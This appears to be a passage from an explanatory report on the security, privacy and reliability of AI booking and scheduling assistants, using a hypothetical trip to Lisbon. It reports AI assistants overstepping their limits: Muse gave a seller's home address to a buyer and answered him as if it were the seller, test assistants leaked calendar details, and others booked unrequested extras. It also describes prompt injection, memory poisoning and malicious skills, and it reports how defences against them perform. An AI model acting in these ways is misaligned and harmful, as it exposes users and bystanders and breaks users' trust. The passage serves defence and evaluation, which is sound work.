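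1. The planning model receives Maya's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the free days, emails Priya, reads the chosen day from her reply, searches for flights and rooms, checks that the total is under £600 and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planning model never sees Priya's reply or the hotel pages.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a day or a price, and the interpreter stores it.
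4. The interpreter labels each stored value with its origin and with who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with a policy, and allows or refuses the call.

Separating planning from reading guarantees that a hidden instruction can't add a step. The planning model finishes the program before the platform opens the hotel's page, so the page can't insert an email to a stranger, although Priya's answer can still determine which branch of the program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

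A malicious page could still corrupt the values in the program, for example by making the reading model return the wrong price or give an attacker's address as the place to send Maya's details. CaMeL therefore also tracks where data came from. Its labels record a value's sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), so a policy could let the assistant send Maya's passport number only to an airline she has approved. The interpreter enforces such a policy every time, but somebody has to write it correctly. The interpreter also can't detect whether a hotel is lying about its own cancellation terms.

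CaMeL's plans also have to anticipate what the assistant will find. If the airline's site unexpectedly asks for a visa number, the planning model can't look at the page and decide what to do. Clicking through websites makes the problem worse, because the plan needs branches for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the extra work on 17 desktop tasks. CaMeL increased the text that models read by about 64%, and the text they wrote from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. Outside models cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents a task, and an additional check on whether the page had misled the reading model roughly doubled that cost.

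The guarantee can also fail when one assistant gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, each with its own CaMeL protection. The first passed text from a database to a second, which sent messages. The second treated everything it received as its user's instructions, so an instruction hidden in the database made it send job applicants' details to an outsider. Maya would face the same risk if her assistant described a hotel to a specialist booking assistant in an ordinary sentence. The researchers solve this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, much as programmers did with database queries. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected assistants and 0.0% with the two channels.

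### From AgentDojo to adaptive attackers

Many of these comparisons use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark whose simulated tasks include handling office email and calendars and arranging travel. It measures both whether an attack succeeds and whether the assistant completes the user's task, because an assistant could avoid every attack by refusing to do anything.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran three defences on the same 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacked ones:

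| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Progent, which limits tool use | 3.82% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

In a comparison run by SecureClaw's developers, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than a third of the ordinary tasks. The developers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, which may have hurt its performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other systems. The loss of usefulness probably also depends on the model, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL lost less with stronger models.

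Approvals don't stop strict limits from reducing task success either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforced limits on an assistant in AgentDojo and simulated a person who approved actions when asked. Task success still fell by 8.6 percentage points.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are also a fixed list that developers can prepare for. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, so newer tests use adaptive attackers, people or programs that revise each attempt based on earlier ones. In July 2026 Anthropic published results from such tests in the Claude Opus 5 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In the test closest to booking a hotel, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. The results below are for models with extended reasoning turned on.

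| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode evidently helps a lot, especially with the weaker models. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 here but better on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, so a good result on one kind of task doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

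Even with zero breaches in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3% by a standard statistical rule, assuming the 129 are a fair sample of what attackers would try. Anthropic also chose the scenarios and sells the product. But it let its attackers practise against the test itself, which is more help than most real attackers have.

Another test in the card compares models from different companies. Anthropic built it with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers, using 1,130 strong attacks from a public competition. The attacks were fixed, so this test is not adaptive. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5%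 of the time, but this figure doesn't account for all the parts of the Muse assistant outside the model, such as Sentinel.

In July, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Anthropic's coding product with 720 attacks across 72 scenarios. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could recognise a harmful software package recommended by an otherwise normal installation guide. A travel assistant might also fail to recognise a fraudulent booking site that looks like a normal supplier's.

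These are large improvements on the previous winter. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt at prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards.

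### What one failure in a thousand means

Suppose a defence fails once in every 1,000 attacks, and each attempt is independent, meaning that its outcome doesn't affect the others. The chance of stopping one attack is 0.999. The chance of stopping all of 1,000 attacks is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63,$$

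or 63%. The 1,000 here counts attacks, not everything the assistant reads. Maya may receive 1,000 emails in a month without a single attack among them.

Real prompt injection attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the attack would have succeeded within 100 attempts about 99% of the time. Anthropic's coding test made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in only 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if successes had been spread evenly and independently.

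The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times in a difficult one has probably learned little that will help the next attempt succeed. Repeated attempts are then less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests, because it assumes that each attempt is independent. But if an attacker does learn from each failure, later attempts can become more likely to succeed, and the calculation then understates the danger.

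Attackers can also send the same invitation to many people. If defenses fail once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who reaches a million users can expect about 1,000 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Those successes may be clustered, because users of one platform mostly share the same model and classifiers. An invitation that works on Maya's assistant may work on thousands of others the same morning, but a vendor that notices can protect them all with one update.

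A low failure rate is therefore more reassuring when an assistant is reading restaurant reviews than when it is making payments. A hard spending limit of £600 still applies when the classifier misses an attack.

### False entries in memory

An instruction hidden on a hotel page normally stops affecting the assistant when the session ends. But if the instruction gets the assistant to save something, the effect can last much longer. Suppose the assistant stores a false note that Maya always books through a certain agency. Months later, it might send her details to that agency, even if the original page is gone. A classifier that inspects new emails and web pages would miss this because the false information would come from the assistant's own saved notes.

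*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this danger in OpenClaw, dividing the assistant's stored information into three kinds. Knowledge covers learned facts and habits, identity covers the assistant's persona, rules and profile of its owner, and capability covers skills, which are add-ons that provide instructions or code for new tasks. OpenClaw loads the files that hold this information at the start of each session and can change many of them itself.

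The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a real Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They prepared 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing a passport scan to an outsider or issuing refunds without review. In most cases, they corrupted the stored information in one session and triggered the harmful action with a request in another. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

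| What the researchers corrupted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

False knowledge made a dangerous action look routine, and false identity information made an attacker's address look like one the owner had approved. In the second case, the model still identified the data it was sending as sensitive, but treated the destination as trusted.

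The researchers sent the corrupting messages as prompts over Telegram, the channel the owner uses, so OpenClaw had reason to treat them as the owner's. These rates therefore don't show how often a stranger's invitation could plant a false memory. The study does show how much damage a false entry can do once it is in memory, and that the models accepted false knowledge in at least 87.5% of cases. All four models now have successors, which may be harder to fool.

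Of three written defences tested on Sonnet 4.5, the best was a security skill that had the model run through a checklist before acting. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for false knowledge and 9.2% for false identity information, but only to 63.8% for corrupted skills.

In another test, the researchers told the assistant to protect its memory and identity files and wait for the owner's approval before changing them. The share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but the share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100% to at most 13.2% depending on the model. Presumably, an owner who answered the requests could still allow the useful changes but would be interrupted more often.

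A platform could keep more of the benefits of memory by labelling each entry with its source, as CaMeL does with values. Maya's assistant could then remember that breakfast starts at seven, according to the hotel's page, but never use that page as evidence of where she wants her payments sent.

### Malicious skills

Skills bypass the model's judgement when they contain code. In Wang, Tu and colleagues' tests on Opus 4.6, harmful instructions written into a skill's description succeeded 3.3% of the time, while harmful code in a skill's script succeeded every time. The model could read and reject the description, but it typically ran the script without inspecting it. One skill with a harmful script correctly looked up an internet address while deleting the assistant's entire workspace in the background.

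Several security companies have found malicious skills in circulation. According to Pirch and colleagues, VirusTotal documented hundreds of them in February 2026. Wang, Tu and colleagues cite counts of 341 malicious skills from Koi Security and 1,467 malicious payloads, the harmful parts of skills, from Snyk. The counts may overlap, so adding them would be misleading. They are small compared with the more than one million skills available, but they don't show how many people installed the malicious ones.

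Wang, Ba and colleagues report a different measure, Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone might exploit, but its developer may have meant no harm. Maya should worry about both vulnerable and malicious skills, but the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are attacks.

Reading a skill before installing it helps only partly. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools, and a sandbox for testing tools from outside them before they get real data. For the Lisbon trip, Maya could avoid the risk by installing no skills, since her calendar, mail and browser are enough.

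If she had already installed a bad skill, uninstalling it might not be enough. Its script could have copied her passwords or written false entries into the assistant's memory, so she would also need to change the passwords and restore the memory files from a copy made before the installation.

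## Arranging things with other people: what is disclosed and whose interests are served

Even when no one is attacking it, an assistant can expose private information by answering a colleague's question in too much detail. Only Maya chose to use the assistant, but how it arranges the Lisbon meeting also affects Jonas and Priya.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging privacy by contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who expects to share medical details with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. The theory describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), all five must fit the norms of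 the setting.

Contextual integrity concerns whether information is appropriate to the setting in which it is shared, not whether it is secret. The hospital knows about Maya's appointment, and anyone who delivers to her knows her address. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a request for product support.

It also differs from consent. When Maya's assistant offers Priya two days, it reveals that Jonas is free on both. Nobody asks Jonas first, and he would hardly expect to be asked, because finding a time requires sharing that much. If the assistant sent Priya all of Jonas's busy hours for the week, it would break the norm under which he shares them with colleagues. Maya's consent wouldn't make that acceptable, because the schedule is Jonas's.

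Suppose Jonas asks whether Maya could meet on Friday afternoon instead, when she has her hospital appointment.

| What the assistant could say | If Jonas asks | If Jonas's assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya is busy at two" | Yes: colleagues normally tell each other this | Yes, for the times under discussion |
| "Maya is at a clinic" | No, unless she has chosen to tell him | No, and his platform might also store it |
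| "Maya prefers mornings" | Usually, because it helps him suggest a time | Better to propose ten o'clock and leave out the general rule |

The same norms apply to Jonas when he uses software, but his assistant's platform and its model provider also receive the answer, and the assistant may permanently store a passing remark in its memory. Maya's assistant can avoid most of this by proposing times without giving reasons.

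### What assistants reveal in tests

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks. The tasks used working copies of applications such as email, calendars and documents, filled with invented data. Each task included information that the assistant should keep from certain people and didn't need to disclose to finish the job. A language model judged each item in the roles of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers counted an item as protected only if all three objected to sharing it.

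Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Google's development kit, had the highest, at 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an assistant that protects information once may leak it the next time. The same model's rate could also differ by more than 10 points between harnesses such as Claude Code.

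These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers wrote instructions that encouraged oversharing, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing, though they never asked for protected information. A model playing three roles may also object to things that real people wouldn't mind.

Assistants leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%, but credit-card information only 17.1%. Card numbers look private wherever they appear, but a model has to judge whether a preference is private from who is receiving it, which is probably harder. Calendars, which an assistant uses to arrange meetings, had the highest leak rate of any source.

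Calendars mix unrelated parts of people's lives, so an assistant that shares a schedule may reveal private details. In one test from *Capable but Careless* (2026), the user asked an assistant to share a Saturday schedule so that a friend could plan a car route. The day's entries included a dog groomer, a shopping trip and another person's fertility treatment. The assistant sent the friend a message that revealed the treatment, and it used all 20 of its permitted steps without finishing the task. AI safety institutes in Singapore and South Korea warn in *SG KR AISI Agent Evaluation Data Leakage 2026* (2026) that an assistant can also leak information when it completes a task successfully. They recommend checking what the assistant retrieved and whom it told, as well as its final answer.

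An assistant can also reveal private information without stating it. In a scenario from *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an assistant schedules a job interview using a calendar that includes confidential meetings, while the other party tries to learn more than it needs. The researchers can count it as a leak when the other party's guess about the private information improves enough, even if no single message reveals that information.

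### Limiting what the assistant can say

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes several ways to reduce these leaks. In AirGapAgent, one model selects the data a task needs, and a second model, which sees only that selection, deals with outsiders. If the first model passed on only Maya's free hours, the second couldn't mention the clinic, even if pressed. But the selection happens before the conversation, so the second model may lack information that Jonas reasonably asks for.

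In another design, the model fills in a form only after writing an "information-flow card" that records who wants each piece of data, what type it is and why they want it. A hotel form might ask for Maya's arrival time and the purpose of her visit. The arrival time helps the hotel prepare her room, but the purpose is probably for marketing, so the assistant could leave it blank. The developers of this design found that the cards reduced leaks while the assistant still completed forms. Other researchers train models to reason about what is appropriate to share, as in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

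Withholding information has a drawback when assistants have to coordinate. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five assistants a private calendar with 16 slots and had them schedule five meetings in turn, with three participants in each. The assistants exchanged messages, then entered the meeting in their own calendars. A meeting counted only if all three participants chose the same slot and it didn't clash with their earlier meetings. Some slots contained errands that an assistant could move for a penalty, and some of these had sensitive labels, such as an appointment at an eating-disorder clinic.

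The seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, and the researchers observed no leaks of the private labels. That is far better than the AgentCIScope results, but the instructions explicitly prohibited sharing such details with people outside the event, and the researchers assumed that everyone reported truthfully. This suggests that a clear rule helps when nobody is trying to get around it.

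The assistants still learned about each other's availability, which is hard to avoid. The researchers also ran conventional scheduling programs on the same tasks. One program told the organiser how inconvenient each slot would be, and it scheduled every meeting. Another, set for maximum privacy, leaked nothing by the researchers' measure but scheduled fewer than half of the meetings.

The kind of information an assistant withholds matters, as well as the amount. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little, but in games where errands had different costs, it had the most unequal division of inconvenience. It mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners couldn't tell who would be most inconvenienced by a change. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less in those games and had the fairest division. Maya's assistant could similarly tell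 Jonas that Friday afternoon would be very hard to move without telling him why.

### Muse and the keyboard buyer

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. When a buyer named Usman asked whether it was still available, Muse immediately said yes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Muse agreed a price and sent Robb's address to Usman, but Robb knew nothing about the sale. When Usman came that evening with his wife and daughter and wrote that he had arrived, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Usman left after about 20 minutes.

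TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* says in its summary that Muse "published" the address, but the article describes Muse giving it to the buyer, apparently in a private conversation.

David Singleton of Meta contacted Robb and said the company was looking into what had happened. Narváez reports in *Muse, IA de Meta, reveló la dirección de un usuario* that Singleton also said that in similar reports Meta had investigated before, Muse had acted on instructions and consents that users had recorded. Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers.

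Both accounts could be partly true. Sellers enter a pickup location so that a buyer can eventually learn it, and Meta's software may have treated entering it as permission to share it. But sellers normally give out an address only after they have accepted an offer and agreed a time when they will be home, and Robb had done neither. Disclosing the address therefore violated contextual integrity, even if a setting allowed it.

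Muse later wrote that it had never asked for consent. That isn't strong evidence, because a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true. Meta's record of what Robb entered and approved would be better evidence.

Muse has checks before emails and purchases, the two examples of sensitive actions in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). These checks don't obviously cover accepting an offer in a Marketplace chat, even though accepting one committed Robb to a sale and brought a stranger to his building. The platform could have withheld the address until he confirmed the buyer and the time. Researchers have begun to study such sales in simulation. In *BazaarBench* (2026), assistants buy and sell second-hand items for their users and can schedule or cancel meetings to hand over the goods.

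### People who never chose the assistant

Usman had not agreed to this either. He told the Guardian he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, and he drove half an hour because he believed the replies. Facebook had added automatic AI replies to Marketplace in March (Gülen, 2026, *Facebook adds Meta AI auto-replies to Marketplace messages*), so buyers there can no longer assume that a person is answering.

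Secretaries have long written letters in other people's names, and Priya has little reason to object if Maya reads and approves an email before her assistant sends it. But if Maya hasn't read the message, Priya might rely on a promise Maya doesn't know about, or reply with something personal that she meant only for Maya. A line saying that an assistant wrote the message would let Priya take that into account when she replies. It would also lead some people to try to manipulate the assistant, but an attacker can guess that one is there anyway.

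Priya's reply enters a system she didn't choose. In *Meta’s AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (Global News, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, says a doctor who connects an assistant to his mailbox may infringe the privacy of patients who email him. Similarly, Muse read a notification on an employee's phone for a Signal message from her sister.

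Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. A guest who mentions an allergy presumably wants the host to remember it when cooking, but may not expect a company to store it or software to use it for other purposes. A dietary restriction can also reveal an illness or a religion. The host can tell Muse to forget something it has learned, but the guest can't, and may not know there is anything to delete.

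Canada's privacy commissioner advises people not to disclose personal details about others when they use AI tools. Maya can't follow that advice if she wants an assistant to arrange meetings, because she has to tell it at least who is coming and when. A platform could instead keep information about other people only until the errand is done. It would then delete Priya's wish to meet near the station after the trip, unless Maya chose to save it. Data-protection law may also give Priya rights over what the platform keeps.

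### How well assistants bargain

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers published *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which AI assistants for simulated customers dealt with AI assistants for simulated restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want two dishes and outdoor seating, and her assistant had to find a suitable restaurant, ask about anything missing from the listing, choose an offer and pay.

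The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's benefit:

$$U = V \times F - P.$$

Here $P$ is the price, $V$ is what the customer would gain from having her whole request met, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 otherwise. $V$ is twice the average price. If a meal normally costs $20, buying it for $18 scores $22 at a suitable restaurant and minus $18 at one without outdoor seating.

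GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers when they were given the three best-matching businesses. Models did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still with more search results. In the restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

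All the models also favoured the first offer they received, which gave businesses a 10 to 30 times greater advantage for responding quickly than for offering better quality. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up published in May 2026, reports that assistants in the earlier market accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time. If Maya's assistant did the same, a hotel could win her booking because it answered quickly or because the platform showed its offer first.

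The follow-up tested whether newer models bargain well for their users. In the calendar tasks, another assistant asked for a meeting at a time when the user was busy. At least three other slots were free for both people, but the researchers set the preferences so that the user's favourite slot was the other person's least favourite.

Suppose three slots are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to Maya. The best slot scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The middle one scores

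$$\frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.9 - 0.3} = 0.5.$$

An assistant that accepts the worst slot completes the task but gets Maya nothing beyond a meeting. The researchers therefore also checked how it reached the result, for example whether it looked at her calendar and proposed a good time before accepting a worse one.

The four models almost always booked the meeting, but on average they settled below the midpoint between the two people's preferences. They did worse at buying, where deals usually closed at or near the highest price the user would pay. In 95% of purchases, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. The other three mostly negotiated diligently but still got poor deals.

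Explicit instructions to advance the user's interests helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.21 on calendar tasks and 0.12 on purchasing tasks on the scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) instead trains a small model by rewarding it for the share of the available value it secures.

These tests also show why privacy affects price. Maya has £370 left for the hotel after buying her flight. If her assistant reveals that figure, a hotel's assistant can quote £185 a night for a room it would have sold for £155. Maya needs to tell her own assistant her maximum, but it doesn't need to pass that on to the hotel.

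Maximising Maya's share isn't always right, though. In the test, one person's gain was the other's loss, but Maya and Jonas will keep working together and both want a useful meeting. Microsoft Research acknowledges that pushing too hard can damage a relationship. Maya might want her assistant to bargain with the hotel but compromise with Priya, which it can only do if she says so or it can recognise the difference between the two situations.

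### Loyalty and commissions

The models in Microsoft's tests got poor deals even though nobody was paying for them to favour the seller. When somebody does pay for that, the user needs a loyal assistant, one that chooses by the user's interests even if a seller or the platform would gain from another choice. If an assistant books Maya a distant hotel, she may be unable to tell whether it carelessly misread the map or disloyally chose the hotel for the commission.

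Suppose two Lisbon hotels have rooms on her dates:

| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Two nights | £310 | £360 |
| Walk to the meeting | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Commission to the platform | None | 10%, or £36 |
| Trip total with the £230 flight | £540 | £590 |

Hotel A is better for Maya, but both hotels cost less than her £600 limit, so the limit won't stop the model from choosing Hotel B. The platform could steer the model towards B without instructing it to prefer B. It could rank B first, because the model tends to choose early offers, or it could search only hotels with which it has an agreement, which would exclude Hotel A. Maya would see a reasonable room within her budget and approve it.

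If the platform charged every hotel the same percentage, it would still earn more when the user booked the more expensive room. At 10%, it would earn £31 from Hotel A and £36 from Hotel B. A fixed fee per booking would remove that difference, but the platform would still earn nothing if the best advice was to stay with a friend or hold the meeting by video.

Paid ranking already affects travellers. When the journalist John Thornhill needed an electronic travel authorisation for Canada, the top sponsored link on Google offered help for C$99, while the official site charged C$7. He could see the cheaper site further down the page, but an assistant that returns one recommendation gives the user nothing to compare it with. Thornhill argues in *AI travel agents?* that companies such as Google will have to convince users that their assistants aren't quietly favouring commercial partners.

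Meta reportedly plans to take a share of Muse's transactions. In its launch announcement, Meta describes Muse as free for most needs, with subscriptions for people who want more, and promises not to share conversations with its advertising systems. That promise protects users' data but doesn't rule out commissions. Meta also launched a version of Muse for small businesses at the end of September. Bagheri asks whose objective Muse will favour if a shopper wants a discount and the grocer wants a higher margin. Separate assistants could each represent one side, but Meta would design both and could profit from a sale at either price.

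The platforms can answer that partnerships also benefit users. A direct agreement with a hotel can give the assistant accurate prices and rooms that are really available. Thornhill's trip shows the need for this, because some online agencies failed to deliver the deals they offered and Expedia's site timed out during a purchase. Google told a travel conference that it was working with industry partners on complete travel services, and its travel product lead said trust and transparency were "paramount".

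Meta points to buyer protection. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which offers free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. These benefits are substantial for someone buying a keyboard but seem less useful for someone booking a hotel room, because there is no item to send back.

Reliable stock and protection are good reasons to choose a partner when they matter to the user. An assistant could recommend Hotel B because it offers free cancellation, tell Maya that it costs £50 more, disclose the commission, and let her choose. Outsiders could test the platform by repeating the same request with the hotels' commissions swapped. If the recommendation switched to whichever hotel paid the higher commission while prices, locations and terms stayed the same, the assistant wouldn't be loyal to the user. The test would also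 have to cover the search results, because a model can choose fairly from a list that already excludes the best hotel.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab want to build assistants that are "loyal by design". Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes their Loyal Agents project, which starts with five jobs: researching a product, buying it, sending feedback, checking an account and returning the product. In their example, an assistant helps a customer buy a dishwasher, report a musty smell and get a refund. The partners plan to start with research that needs no login and add account access and payments later.

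The plan mainly covers tasks that go as intended and leaves negotiation and dealings between several assistants for later, so it doesn't yet address how an assistant should bargain with a hotel's software or divide inconvenience between Maya and Jonas. The dishwasher customer also chooses from a default source, a shortlist based on Consumer Reports' own tests, but the customer asked for it by name and knows who compiled it.

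## Mistakes without an attacker: wrong bookings, invented facts and overreach

Maya's assistant can leave her with the wrong room even if every seller is honest and nobody hides instructions in a web page. There are at least four kinds of failure that can cause this, though people often call them all hallucinations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Failure | On Maya's trip | What would help |
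|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request | The assistant assumes that the two hotel nights start on the day of the meeting, and books Wednesday to Friday | Showing Maya the whole plan before booking |
| Executing it wrongly | It plans for 9 March, types 09/03 into a form that puts the month first, and books 3 September | Software that compares the booking with the plan |
| Inventing a fact | It tells her the fare is refundable, though the airline's page doesn't mention refunds | Taking such facts only from the seller's text, and showing her the source |
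| Doing more than she asked | It also books a £45 airport transfer | Permissions and an outgoing gate that stop the extra purchase |

Comparing the booking with the plan would catch the September room but not the Wednesday check-in, because there the plan itself is wrong. The transfer would be overreach even if it were punctual and cheap. One failure can also cause another. If Maya wrongly believes the fare is refundable, she may approve a ticket she would otherwise have refused.

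### A simulated airline

Much of the evidence on bookings comes from a test in which the model works for the airline. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and includes 50 tasks. In each task, one language model plays a customer with a goal, and the model under test plays the customer-service agent. The agent can look up and change reservations through tools, but it must follow the airline's written policy. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

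When the conversation ends, a program compares the reservation database with the single correct outcome and checks that the customer got any information the task required. This is fast and objective, but a model can pass after making the right change without the customer's confirmation, even if the policy requires it. An unrequested booking would fail the task, but needlessly reading a customer's records would not, because reading doesn't change the database.

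GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, succeeded in 35.2% of attempts at the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also examined 36 of its failures in a similar test involving an online shop. In 55% of them the model used a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it broke or misunderstood a rule, and in most of the rest it did only part of what the customer wanted.

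An average success rate doesn't show whether a model always fails the same tasks or occasionally fails any of them. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If a model attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the number of ways to pick *k* successful attempts, divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. The researchers then average this over all tasks. With four successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 0.8, pass^2 is 6/10, and pass^5 is 0.

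Suppose one model always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two, while a second has an 80% chance on every task. Both average 80%, but their pass^5, the average chance of solving a task on all five attempts, is 80% for the first and about 33% for the second. Users of the first model can learn which tasks to do themselves, while users of the second have to check everything. GPT-4o was closer to the second model. On the shop tasks, it succeeded more than 60% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

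Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This works for code because a test can pick out the version that works. But if an assistant made five attempts at booking Maya a non-refundable room, she would have to pay for all five, even if only one was right.

### Airline scores in 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54.0% on the airline tasks in August 2025, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The newest results come from *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the test that Yano, Hirako and colleagues published in October 2026. In that test, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 90.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 84.7%. These are averages over three attempts, so pass^3 would probably be lower.

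Errors in the test caused some of the earlier failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Yano and colleagues found that, after revisions to the test, about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still impossible or had no single right answer. On six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27.8% of the time in the English original and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, it succeeded 95.1% of the time in English.

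The original scoring could also inflate results, because it discarded attempts in which a model repeatedly returned nothing. A small model called Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. The airline tasks are public, and Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, worried that a system could recall the airline's rules from its training data, so they renamed the airline and replaced every value in its policy for their own test. A newer banking version of τ-bench suggests that it matters whether a model already has the rules. The model has to find the bank's policy itself, and leading models succeed on about 25% of tasks on a single attempt, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). Supplying the relevant documents raises that only to about 40%.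 Maya's assistant will often have to find the rules itself too, since each airline and hotel has its own terms.

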